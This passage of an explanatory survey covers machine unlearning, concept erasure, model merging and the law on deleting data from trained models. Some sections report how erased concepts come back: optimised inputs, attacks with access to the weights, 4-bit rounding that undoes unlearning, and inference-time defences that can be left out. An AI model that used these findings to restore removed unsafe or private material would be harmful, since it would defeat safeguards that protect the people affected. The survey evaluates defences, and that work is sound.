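A cautious edit that spares similar concepts can also fail to remove the target. In the tests of unsafe content in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025), the original model produced the target in 65% of images. ESD reduced this to 34%, but the score for preserving similar concepts fell from 0.59 to 0.13. UCE kept that score at 0.55 but still produced the target in 60% of images. UCE edits only the layers that take the prompt as input, so it probably does little to prevent unsafe images when the prompt doesn't name the unsafe content.

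### The Genμ challenge

Several of the researchers behind FADE also organised the Generative Machine Unlearning Challenge, or Genμ, at the 2025 U&ME workshop. Thakral, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Genμ*, present it as a common benchmark for a field in which each paper had chosen its own tests. Every team started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a list of concepts to remove. According to the Genμ Challenge's *About the Challenge*, a team could choose one of three tasks:

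- Single removal, with 20 models that each forget one concept
- Multiple removal, with one model that forgets several concepts at once
- Continual removal, with one model that forgets concepts as a series of requests arrives

The Erasing-Retention-Robustness (ERR) score is the harmonic mean of five results. They measure whether the target has gone, whether unrelated concepts survive, whether close neighbours survive, and whether the target stays away under indirect prompts and under adversarial ones. Suppose a model scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.50 in that order. The ordinary average is 0.65, but the ERR score is

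5 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.90 + 1/0.20 + 1/0.70 + 1/0.50) ≈ 0.47

Raising the score for close neighbours from 0.20 to 0.80 would raise the ERR score to 0.73. Thorough erasure therefore can't make up for the damage done by a method like ESD, which scores only 20% on the neighbours of German Shepherd.

Thakral, Pathak and colleagues ran widely used unlearning algorithms as baselines and report both strengths and limitations. *The Genμ Challenge @ U&Me 2025 Workshop* (2025) offered co-authorship of a paper to the three highest-scoring teams if they beat the baseline. The challenge's page lists no winner, only a notice that an announcement will follow, so Genμ is better evidence of how to score a removal than of which method removes concepts best.

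The scoring also has two weaknesses. Both robustness tests use prompts, and neither checks whether further training brings the concept back. Ties go to the team that changed the weights less, which rewards precision, but in language models, rounding the weights undid small changes most easily.

### Do erased concepts come back?

The ESD paper claimed in 2023 that even someone with the model's weights could not circumvent its erasure. Gandikota and Bau, who co-wrote it, later helped show that this was possible. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an input optimised to bring it back. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated concepts.

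| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All five methods looked successful with an ordinary prompt. With the optimised input, however, models edited with UCE and ESD-x could still largely draw the concept. STEREO and gradient ascent resisted this input much better, but did far more damage to unrelated concepts. Resisting one test also did not guarantee resisting another, as the concept came back in 21.2% of STEREO's images in a different test.

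Lu and colleagues divide methods into two groups. Methods in the first, such as UCE and ESD, steer the model away from a concept it could still draw. Methods in the second, such as gradient ascent, make images of the concept unlikely whatever the input. The first group suppresses output, while the second comes closer to removing the concept.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025), an independent benchmark, found a similar weakness. Existing methods largely failed when tested on inputs other than text. In the hardest setting, where the tester had access to the weights, the erased concept reappeared more than 90% of the time unless the erasure method had used adversarial training.

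The main defense against attempts to bring back a removed concept is adversarial training. The developer searches for inputs that make the concept reappear and trains the model against those too, as STEREO does. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) criticizes an earlier method of this kind, AdvUnlearn, for describing the concept only in text, and adds images because a word poorly captures what a concept looks like. *M-ErasureBench* proposes an add-on called IRECE, which disturbs the parts of the developing image that match the concept. It needs no retraining and lowered the rate of reappearance by up to 40%. But because it works during generation, anyone who runs the model on their own machine could presumably leave it out.

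Kumar and colleagues present BLOCK as an answer to that problem, because the transcoder is part of the model and nobody can simply detach it. In one test with adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the concept returned in 25.2% of cases with BLOCK, 43.4% with UCE and 58.1% with the original model. This is a clear improvement, but the claim of permanence is too strong. The original weights of these generators are public, so a user who has them could put the old layer back. The concept may also be recoverable without those weights, because BLOCK changes only what the prompt delivers to the image generator. The rest of the model keeps whatever it learned about drawing the concept, and inputs other than text brought out this kind of knowledge in *M-ErasureBench*.

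### Video and speech

All these experiments used still images. ESD's formula would apply to any diffusion model that predicts noise with and without a prompt, including one for video or speech, and UCE's would apply wherever a prompt enters through cross-attention. However, the results might not carry over. A video can show a concept in only some frames, so a test on single frames could miss it. An edit could also leave every frame acceptable but make the movement between them unnatural.

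Removing a speaker's voice is a different problem because some speech generators copy a voice from a short recording that the user supplies, so the prompt may contain no name for ESD or UCE to redirect. Retraining without the speaker's recordings would not help much, because a generator that can copy strangers could still copy her. The generator would instead have to recognise her voice in the user's recording and speak in a different one, while still copying people who sound like her. This is output suppression, and as with the German Shepherd and the Malinois, the difficulty is suppressing one without affecting the other. Tests would therefore need recordings of similar voices as well as hers.

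## What else do workshops on unlearning and editing cover?

The Genμ challenge was part of the U&ME workshop, which also invites research on combining, compressing and adapting trained models. U&ME met at the computer vision conferences ECCV 2024 in Milan and ICCV 2025 in Hawaii, and ECCV (2026) scheduled the third meeting for 9 September in Malmö. Two other workshops deal mainly with unlearning: MUGen, at the ICML machine learning conference in Vancouver in July 2025, and MUV, at the CVPR vision conference in Denver in June 2026.

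### Calls for papers and accepted papers

The U&ME workshop's 2025 call lists nearly the same topics as its first call, U&ME (2024), but adds model merging. The table compares these calls with MUGen's *ICML 2025 Workshop on Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* (2025) and MUV's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026). The column for U&ME 2026 is based on a one-sentence list in OmnAI Lab's *Paper at COLM 2026 & organizing the 3rd U&Me workshop at ECCV'26!* (2026). The lab helps organise the workshop, but its list is short, so the workshop may also have welcomed topics missing from that column.

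| Topic named | U&ME 2024 | U&ME 2025 | U&ME 2026 | MUGen 2025 | MUV 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model editing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prompts only |
| Stitching | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Compression | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Domain adaptation | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Lifelong learning, unlearning and editing | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
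| Merging, including experts | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Benchmarks and evaluation | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Formal guarantees | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Resistance to later fine-tuning | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Recognition of faces or medical images | – | – | – | – | Yes |

U&ME's organisers gave it a wide scope because a developer may have to change a model to run it on a device with little memory, as well as to fix a safety problem. MUGen's organisers put more weight on proof that material has been removed from a model, because they think preference training only suppresses unwanted outputs.

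The accepted papers match these calls only loosely. CVF's *Unlearning and Model Editing Workshop and Challenge* (2025), the proceedings of the Hawaii meeting, contains five papers, and no title mentions stitching or domain adaptation. One is the Genμ paper, one uses unlearning to reduce bias in vision models, and one merges models that each outline a single class of object. The other two appear not to change the weights. One compresses the keys and values that a language model stores while processing text, and the other protects copyrighted material during image generation. U&ME (2024) scheduled four papers as talks in Milan, two of which concerned removal. One presented a set of sliders for controlling and erasing concepts in image generators, and the other presented DeepClean, which resets privacy-sensitive weights.

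MUV's accepted papers are more uniform, as all five in CVF's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026) are about unlearning. Two of them concern evaluation, a topic missing from MUV's call for papers. MUGen's three contributed talks were on removing a speaker's voice from a speech generator, forgetting a whole distribution instead of samples from it, and detecting traces of unlearning. MUGen also accepted *Unleashing Uncertainty* (2025), which extends a method for classifiers that makes a model less certain about the data to be forgotten.

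### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned models

Model merging combines several fine-tuned copies of the same model without training the result again. Much of it builds on *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which introduced the task vector. This is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

To combine two abilities, the developer adds both task vectors to the original weights, and to weaken an ability, subtracts its task vector:

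θ_merged = θ_original + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

θ_weakened = θ_original − ατ

λ₁, λ₂ and α set the strength of each change. Suppose a model has only three weights, and a developer has fine-tuned separate copies on law, medicine and toxic text. With all strengths at 1, the arithmetic is as follows.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.3 |
| Fine-tuned on law | 1.3 | 0.52 | −0.7 |
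| Law task vector | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.4 |
| Fine-tuned on medicine | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Medicine task vector | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic text | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Toxicity task vector | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Original + law + medicine | 1.5 | 1.02 | −0.2 |
| Original − toxicity | 1.2 | 0.50 | −0.7 |

In the last row, the developer first makes one model more toxic in order to make another less toxic. This method needs no examples of good behaviour, and the 2022 paper found that it reduced toxic output while keeping performance on other tasks. According to *Task Vector Bases* (2025), later researchers have also used subtraction against untruthful answers, social biases and hallucinations.

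Task vectors can also stand in for missing data. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the formula for an analogy, in which the wanted task is to A as B is to C:

τ_wanted = τ_A + (τ_B − τ_C)

For example, a developer might want a model to rate restaurant reviews but have ratings only for product reviews. The developer could take the task vector for rating product reviews, add the one for predicting restaurant text and subtract the one for predicting product text.

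Subtraction can remove data exactly, rather than only suppress an output, if the developer fine-tuned each copy separately and then added the task vectors. Subtracting the law vector then leaves the model that the developer would have built without the law documents, provided those documents played no part in choosing the strengths. This works for the same reason as sharded training.

Subtracting a toxicity vector from the original model comes with no such guarantee. The original learned about toxicity in pretraining, and a short fine-tuning run on toxic text may not move the weights the same way. The usual test wouldn't reveal the difference, because it measures the model's outputs without comparing the model to a retrained one. For example, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) scores subtraction by how far accuracy on the target task falls while the model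 keeps at least 95% of its performance on a control task.

### When merged models conflict

In the example, the law copy lowered the third weight by 0.4 and the medicine copy raised it by 0.5. These changes add up to 0.1, so the merged model keeps almost the original weight and neither speciality gets the change it needs, a problem called interference. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that addition relies on different task vectors being nearly perpendicular. Even then, the merged model can behave in ways that adding the vectors would not predict, because a model's output isn't a linear function of its weights.

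*TIES-Merging* (2023) proposed a simple way to reduce interference, which *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes in three steps:

1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. Here the law vector's 0.02 becomes 0.
2. For each weight, add up the changes and keep the sign of the total. Here all three totals are positive.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, scale the result and add it to the original weights.

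The averages are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, so at full strength the merged weights are 1.25, 1.0 and 0.2. The third weight now suits medicine perfectly but doesn't suit law at all. When two changes conflict, TIES keeps the larger one, which works well only if the other model still performs well without its change. The 2023 paper reports better merged models across several settings, so this condition often seems to hold.

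Merging can also balance two properties of a single ability. OmnAI Lab announced Evo-L2S, a method that merges reasoning models to shorten their reasoning. It produces a range of merged models with different balances of accuracy and length, and the developer chooses among them.

### Averaging unlearned models

Unlearning methods are sensitive to their settings, so developers often run one many times and keep the best result. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, ask whether averaging the weights of a few unlearned models could replace most of these runs. (A "soup" is a model made by averaging others.) They found that the training loss is a poor guide to success. It keeps improving while the test results first get better and then worse. They measure the results with a deviation score,

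DS = 100 × √( forget² + (1 − retain)² )

where "forget" and "retain" are the extraction strengths for the material to forget and to keep, each from 0 to 1. A model that still has everything scores 100, and so does one that has lost everything. A model with 0.1 and 0.7 scores 31.6. Good models thus lie somewhere between the original and a model that has forgotten too much, and the researchers found that the weights between separate unlearned models often give better results than any of the models themselves.

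Their main method, EfficientSoup, starts from the original model and two unlearned ones:

1. It mixes the original with the better of the two unlearned models, using a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible proportions.
2. It keeps the best mixture found.
3. It mixes that one with the second unlearned model in the same way.

The whole search takes six to eight mixtures. For a one-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU, measuring extraction strength took about three seconds, while a run of gradient difference took over ten minutes.

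The table shows the results on WMDP for a model with seven billion weights. BS-T was the strongest of the seven unlearning methods tested. The hazardous score combines accuracy on biology and cybersecurity.

| Method | Hazardous questions, best tuned run | Hazardous questions, EfficientSoup | MMLU, best tuned run | MMLU, EfficientSoup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 27.0% | 26.0% | 44.4% | 49.3% |
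| NPO | 28.6% | 27.4% | 50.1% | 51.2% |
| SimNPO | 29.0% | 28.2% | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| BS-T | 26.6% | 25.9% | 52.6% | 54.1% |

The original model scored 52.8% and 58.5%, so averaging improved both sides of the trade-off, but the MMLU score remained below the original's. Averaging helped weak methods most, raising the overall score on TOFU by 14–38% for gradient difference and by 1–4% for BS-T. Even after its largest gain, the model unlearned with gradient difference gave poor answers, rated 2.2 for language quality compared with 6.3 for the original.

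EfficientSoup cut computing time on TOFU by about 70%, almost entirely by running the unlearning method twice instead of seven times. A developer who normally needs only three or four runs would save less.

Yang and colleagues also tested PerformanceSoup, which averages the models left over from tuning, giving better ones more weight and adding a model only if it improves the mixture. Simply averaging all seven candidates for gradient difference on a Qwen model, without this check, gave an overall score of 5.98, slightly below the best single run at 6.01. PerformanceSoup reached 7.11.

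Averaging an unlearned model with the original is risky because the original's weights contain the unwanted material. The averaged models resisted jailbreaks and prompts reworded into other languages about as well as the tuned models did, but on relearning tests some did better and others worse. Averaging also shrinks the changes unlearning made to the weights, so 4-bit rounding might undo more of them.

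### Stitching models and merging experts

Adding weights makes sense only if the same weight has a similar role in each model, which is why merging usually starts from copies of one original. Model stitching can join models of different designs. The developer takes the early layers of model A and the later layers of model B, freezes both and trains a matrix S to connect them:

output = B_late( S · A_early(x) )

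If A's internal vectors have 4,096 components and B's have 2,048, S has about 8.4 million weights. That is a small number to train, and both parent models stay unchanged. Stitching could, for example, give an existing language model a newer image encoder. Researchers also use stitching to measure how similarly two models represent information. If a simple S makes the combination work, the models' representations are similar where they are joined.

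"MoErging", U&ME's term for mixture-of-experts merging, avoids interference by keeping the specialised models separate as experts. A router chooses one or more of them for each input. In the three-weight example, the system would use −0.7 for the third weight on a legal question and 0.2 on a medical one, so the two values would not have to be combined. But the developer has to store every expert and depends on the router to pick the right one. Deleting an expert also deletes whatever only that expert learned, as in REX. For exact data removal, the developer would also have to retrain the router if it was trained on the same data.

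### Pruning and other compression

Pruning sets weights to zero. Unstructured pruning does so one weight at a time and can be written as

θ_pruned = θ ⊙ M

where M is a mask of zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Take the weights 0.9, 0.05, −0.4 and 0.02, and keep the larger half. The mask is 1, 0, 1, 0, and the pruned weights are 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0. Structured pruning removes larger units such as whole layers, which makes the model faster on ordinary hardware.

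*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) found, both in theory and in experiments, that pruning a model narrows the gap between approximate unlearning and retraining. The paper recommends pruning a model before unlearning, or encouraging sparse weights during unlearning. This probably works because fewer weights are left to carry traces of the forget set. But pruning can also remove useful abilities from a language model, so a developer would have to weigh that loss against easier unlearning.

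The pruning mask can also retain a trace of deleted data. If the model had never trained on a certain document, the second weight in the example might have been 0.5 instead of 0.05, and pruning would have kept it and removed the −0.4 weight. Adjusting the values of the surviving weights can't change which weights were pruned. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) describes removing deleted data's influence on pruning as an open problem.

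Two other forms of compression, quantization and distillation, have opposite effects on unlearning. Quantizing the eight-billion-weight Llama model from 16 to 4 bits per weight shrinks it from about 16 gigabytes to 4. But quantization to 4 bits also restored much of the material that models had supposedly forgotten. Distillation, which can transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller student model, helped keep such material out when the student started from fresh or heavily damaged weights.

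### Adapters for new domains

Domain adaptation makes a model work better on a new kind of data, such as X-rays or contracts. The efficient way is to train a low-rank adapter, BA, on top of the frozen weights W₀. Let W₀ have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), let B be the column (1, 2), and let A be the row (0.1, −0.2). Then BA has the rows (0.1, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.4), and the adapted layer uses

(1.1, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.6)

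The developer can keep BA separate and switch it on only for the new domain. Alternatively, the developer can add BA to the weights, so that answers take no extra computation, and subtract it later. An adapter is therefore a compact task vector, and developers can merge adapters as they merge task vectors.

This makes some removals easy to plan for. A company could train one adapter per customer and delete it when the customer leaves. A rank-16 adapter for all the feed-forward matrices in the small Llama model has about 28 million weights, or 57 megabytes at 16 bits, so adapters for a thousand customers would take 57 gigabytes. If a customer wants only one record removed, the company can retrain that customer's adapter without the record, as with sharded fine-tuning data.

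### Deletion requests that keep coming

Without separate adapters or shards, a developer usually has to apply each new unlearning request to the already modified model, so small losses can compound. If unlearning preserves 98% of the model's remaining ability each time, 36% of its original ability is left after 50 requests and 8% after 127.

Losses also accumulate in practice, though perhaps less regularly. PaperNotes' *MLUBench* (2026) summarises a benchmark in which models that process both text and images have to forget 127 real entities over time. It includes 5,105 images and 15,414 questions about them. Existing unlearning methods collapsed as the deletions added up. *MLUBench* attributes this mainly to damaged alignment between text and images, so that the model no longer connects pictures with the right words. The proposed remedy, LUMoE, uses low-rank adapters and a mixture of experts,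 presumably to keep the changes for different requests apart. Genμ's continual task poses the same problem for image generators.

Another option is to go back to the original model each time and unlearn all the requests together, much as the batch-equivalent editors do with facts. This avoids building on a damaged model, but each new request takes more computation than the last. With 127 requests of equal size, the developer would process 8,128 requests' worth of data instead of 127. Handling requests in monthly batches reduces the computation, but the developer must still keep the original weights and every item that people have asked it to delete.

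### How far this is one field

The argument for treating these topics as one field is that they share methods and people. Merging, editing and unlearning all change the weights of a finished model while trying to limit side effects, and adapters are useful for all three. Li and colleagues go further and treat unlearning as a special case of editing. Iacopo Masi of Sapienza University helped organise all three U&ME meetings as well as MUV, and Sijia Liu and Eleni Triantafillou were invited speakers at both MUGen and MUV.

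The aims are much less alike, and so are the tests.

| Technique | Intended change | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Data removal | The model loses the influence of certain examples | Comparison with a retrained model |
| Model editing | An answer and its consequences change | Reliability, generality, locality and portability |
| Merging | One model gains the abilities of several | Accuracy compared with each specialised model |
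| Compression | The model needs less memory or computation | Size, speed and general ability |
| Domain adaptation | The model improves on a new kind of data | Accuracy on that data |

An edit has to change some of a model's answers, whereas compression ideally leaves them all alone, so the workshops are best understood as sharing a set of tools. A new way to compute a small weight change may help with several of these problems, but showing that it works for one is little evidence that it works for the others. For example, a model compressed to 4 bits can pass all the usual compression tests and still reveal a leaked address that unlearning had removed.

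## What do the law and current practice ask of unlearning?

The woman with the leaked address would probably start from the law rather than from a definition chosen by researchers. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. They need a ground, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and there are exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal obligations and some research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, calls erasure one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights, according to Europrivacy's *EDPB identifies challenges hindering the full implementation of the right to erasure*.

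A company can delete the page with her address from its stored training data. It is less clear whether Article 17 also applies to a model already trained on the page. Unlearning papers often assume that it does, but Cooper and colleagues note that this is still debated. The answer depends largely on whether the model's weights contain personal data.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data because its weights hold no records about individuals. That September, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position. In response, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and left regulators to decide case by case whether a model is.

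The EDPB accepts that a model usually has no records that anyone could isolate. But it considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and that information can relate to a person even if only software can read it. To count as anonymous, a model has to pass two tests:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data is insignificant.
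- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant too.

Both tests cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models, such as a speech generator fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice, fail them by design.

This approach fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's, since models can reproduce some training passages word for word without storing them as records. It also makes the outcome depend on the available attacks. If a reworded question brings back the address, the model would probably fail. With published weights, a short fine-tuning run or rounding to 4 bits seems to take little enough compute to count as a reasonably likely means, though a regulator would have to decide that. Because the tests cover everyone in the training data, unlearning one woman's address can't make the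 whole model anonymous.

The standard for anonymity may soon change, because the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI*, report that these are to replace a 2014 opinion, which the EDPB had told regulators to use when assessing AI models. Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* lists three criteria in the draft: nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. Under the draft, data that meet all three are safely anonymous, and other data need further analysis.

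Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each could do with them. A customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model has fewer ways to extract data than the developer, who has the weights and perhaps the original text. The same model might therefore count as anonymous for the customer but not for the developer. The consultation runs until 30 October 2026. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the definition of personal data, and in June 2026 the EDPB urged lawmakers not to adopt that change.

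### What European regulators can require

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also in draft, state that with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. They therefore recommend precautions when collecting data, such as skipping sites that structurally contain sensitive data and filtering out telephone numbers by their format.

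Under the draft, a developer that can process its data without identifying the people in it doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer their requests. It can decline an erasure request unless the person supplies information that identifies her. The woman may therefore have to send the company her address, and probably links to the pages, before it has to act.

The EDPB's 2024 opinion mentions unlearning only as an optional safeguard. Developers often justify training on scraped data by their "legitimate interest", which must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned. The EDPB lists measures that can help a developer meet this condition. One is to let people report that a model has repeated their data and explain how to reproduce the problem, so that the developer can assess unlearning techniques. Others are a waiting period between collecting data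 and training on them, an unconditional opt-out, output filters, and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training. The EDPB does not say when removal and suppression can replace each other, or how a developer should prove that unlearning worked.

Regulators have stronger powers when the training itself was unlawful. They can restrict processing, fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Any order must be proportionate, so regulators must weigh factors such as the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement and whether the order is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider that the developer could retrain the model.

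When a company deploys someone else's model, regulators should consider whether it checked how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer can demonstrate that running the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, and any earlier violation in obtaining the data should not affect it. This gives developers a strong reason to claim that unlearning has made a model anonymous, but the EDPB warns that merely asserting this is not enough.

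### Orders to delete whole models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models or algorithms outright. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos from closed accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about data collected from children without their parents' permission. It also had to destroy the algorithms derived from that data.

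Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It stops a company from profiting from data it should not have had, and because the model is deleted, nobody has to test whether unlearning worked. But both companies agreed to these terms in settlements, and their models were far smaller than current language models. The cases don't show what the FTC would demand if a tiny share of a large model's training text were unlawful. Deleting such a model would also remove what it had learned from everyone else's text, which machine unlearning was originally meant to avoid.

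### Does a model hold copies of what it learned?

Copyright raises a similar question about the weights. In November 2025, a German and an English court reached different answers.

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the text was present only in the weights. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics largely unchanged. The court also held that the text and data mining exception, which allows some copying for automated analysis, did not cover this memorisation.

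In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency dropped its claims about Stable Diffusion's training and outputs during the trial, but still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the United Kingdom. The High Court accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that the model was not one because its weights had never stored Getty's pictures.

The facts of the two judgments are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. Models memorise some training examples and not others, so a language model could contain nine well-known lyrics while an image generator contains no usable copy of most of its training pictures. The courts also considered different legal claims, reproduction in Munich and dealing in an infringing copy in London.

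The two views have nearly opposite consequences for unlearning, however. If the weights contain a reproduction, an output filter hides it but leaves it in place, so the developer has a reason to remove the lyrics from the model. Only the outputs matter if the weights contain no copy. Neither view is settled, since the Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it and the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

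Removing the original works may not prevent infringing outputs either. Cooper and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because people had taken and licensed their own photos of him, for example at Disney World. Filters that suppress outputs can't reliably separate an infringing picture from a lawful parody, because US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, and no formula decides that.

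Retraining a model without a particular work does not reliably show whether that work caused an output. If the retrained model produces the same picture, a developer might argue that the work was not the cause. Cooper and colleagues reject this as proof, because other copies or derivative works may remain in the data. A different picture is also weak evidence that the work was the cause, because two training runs on identical data can give different outputs for the same prompt.

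### Testing the argument on one deletion request

Cooper and colleagues argue that removing data from a model and preventing an output are different goals, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. They also distinguish a model from its outputs, and those outputs from how people use them, and say that either kind of intervention can have unintended effects. The request about the leaked address is a real case in which these points apply.

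The developer first has to find the data. The address may appear on the page that leaked it, in a court report and in a neighbour's post, in a different format each time. Laws often define deletion in terms of a user's account, but scraped text isn't organised by person. The developer also has to decide whether to delete documents that mention the woman only in passing.

If the company found every copy and retrained, it would answer the objection that it had no right to train on the data, but retraining could take too long. California requires a response within 45 days, which a business can extend to 90, while retraining one of the largest models could take many months. The new model could still output the address if a user pasted it into the prompt or an agent found it on the web. A model can also infer private facts it never trained on. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a model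 combines a prompt about someone with patterns from similar people and reveals the person's state of health.

Suppose the developer adds an output filter instead. The filter has to recognise the address, so the company has to keep some form of the information she asked it to delete. Keeping only a coded fingerprint of the address would expose less, but the filter would then miss the address if it were written another way. The filter might also block the answer to a harmless question about a dentist in the same building. It can't control what people do with other answers, such as a description of her street that helps someone who already knows roughly where she lives.

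| Response | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the page from the dataset | Future models don't train on it | The current model |
| Retrain without every known copy | The deleted copies have no influence | Missed copies, inference and text in prompts |
| Apply an unlearning method | The address is harder to bring out | Possibly the address itself, in the weights |
| Filter outputs | Users of the service rarely see the address | The weights and the filter's own record |

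Which response is enough depends on the reason for the request. A filter doesn't address the woman's complaint if she objects that the company used her data without permission, but it may help more than retraining if she only wants to keep strangers from finding her. A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice provides a precedent for accepting suppression. It required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name in the EU versions of its search engine, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying information.

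The argument is convincing because it doesn't depend on how well any method scores. Even perfect removal would not address text in the prompt, and the training data would still be in the weights behind a perfect filter. Cooper and colleagues also predict that unlearning technology is unlikely to improve much soon. That prediction is less certain, given the later results with filtered data and reserved weights, though neither method would help with this request.

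They recommend that courts and regulators expect reasonable best efforts, not perfect results. They suggest judging efforts at suppression by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. This standard seems workable if the test includes what an attacker could really do. A developer that publishes its weights should have to test against more than prompts.

### What developers do

The best evidence on practice comes from a July 2025 discussion between academic researchers and data protection regulators, organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, report that the experts agreed developers were not routinely retraining models or changing their weights to meet removal demands. Most relied on filters to keep unwanted material from users. Some also used fine-tuning to teach a model not to output certain information.

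The experts also agreed that "exact" unlearning is a misleading name, because retraining guarantees only that the deleted text is gone, and the model may still work out the same facts from other text. Some reserved the word "unlearning" for retraining and changes to the weights, while others included filters. At least one expert thought that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs, since users can get around filters. Another suggested considering non-technical remedies, such as paying or crediting people for their data.

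Saving up deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining may not work in practice either. One expert warned that companies might hesitate, because removing a lot of data can weaken the new model. Another expected developers to train new base models less often as model families mature, and to update old ones instead. A person's data could then stay in the weights through several new versions.

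The agreement is informative, but it doesn't independently confirm Cooper and colleagues' paper, because Cooper and co-author Ken Ziyu Liu were among the four academic experts. Gray and Smith also summarise what these experts believed rather than company records, so their account can't rule out that a developer has used unlearning or editing in a particular case.

Meta's precautions for Llama 3, a filter on web domains and Llama Guard 3, are typical. Neither removes one person's address from a model that has already learned it.
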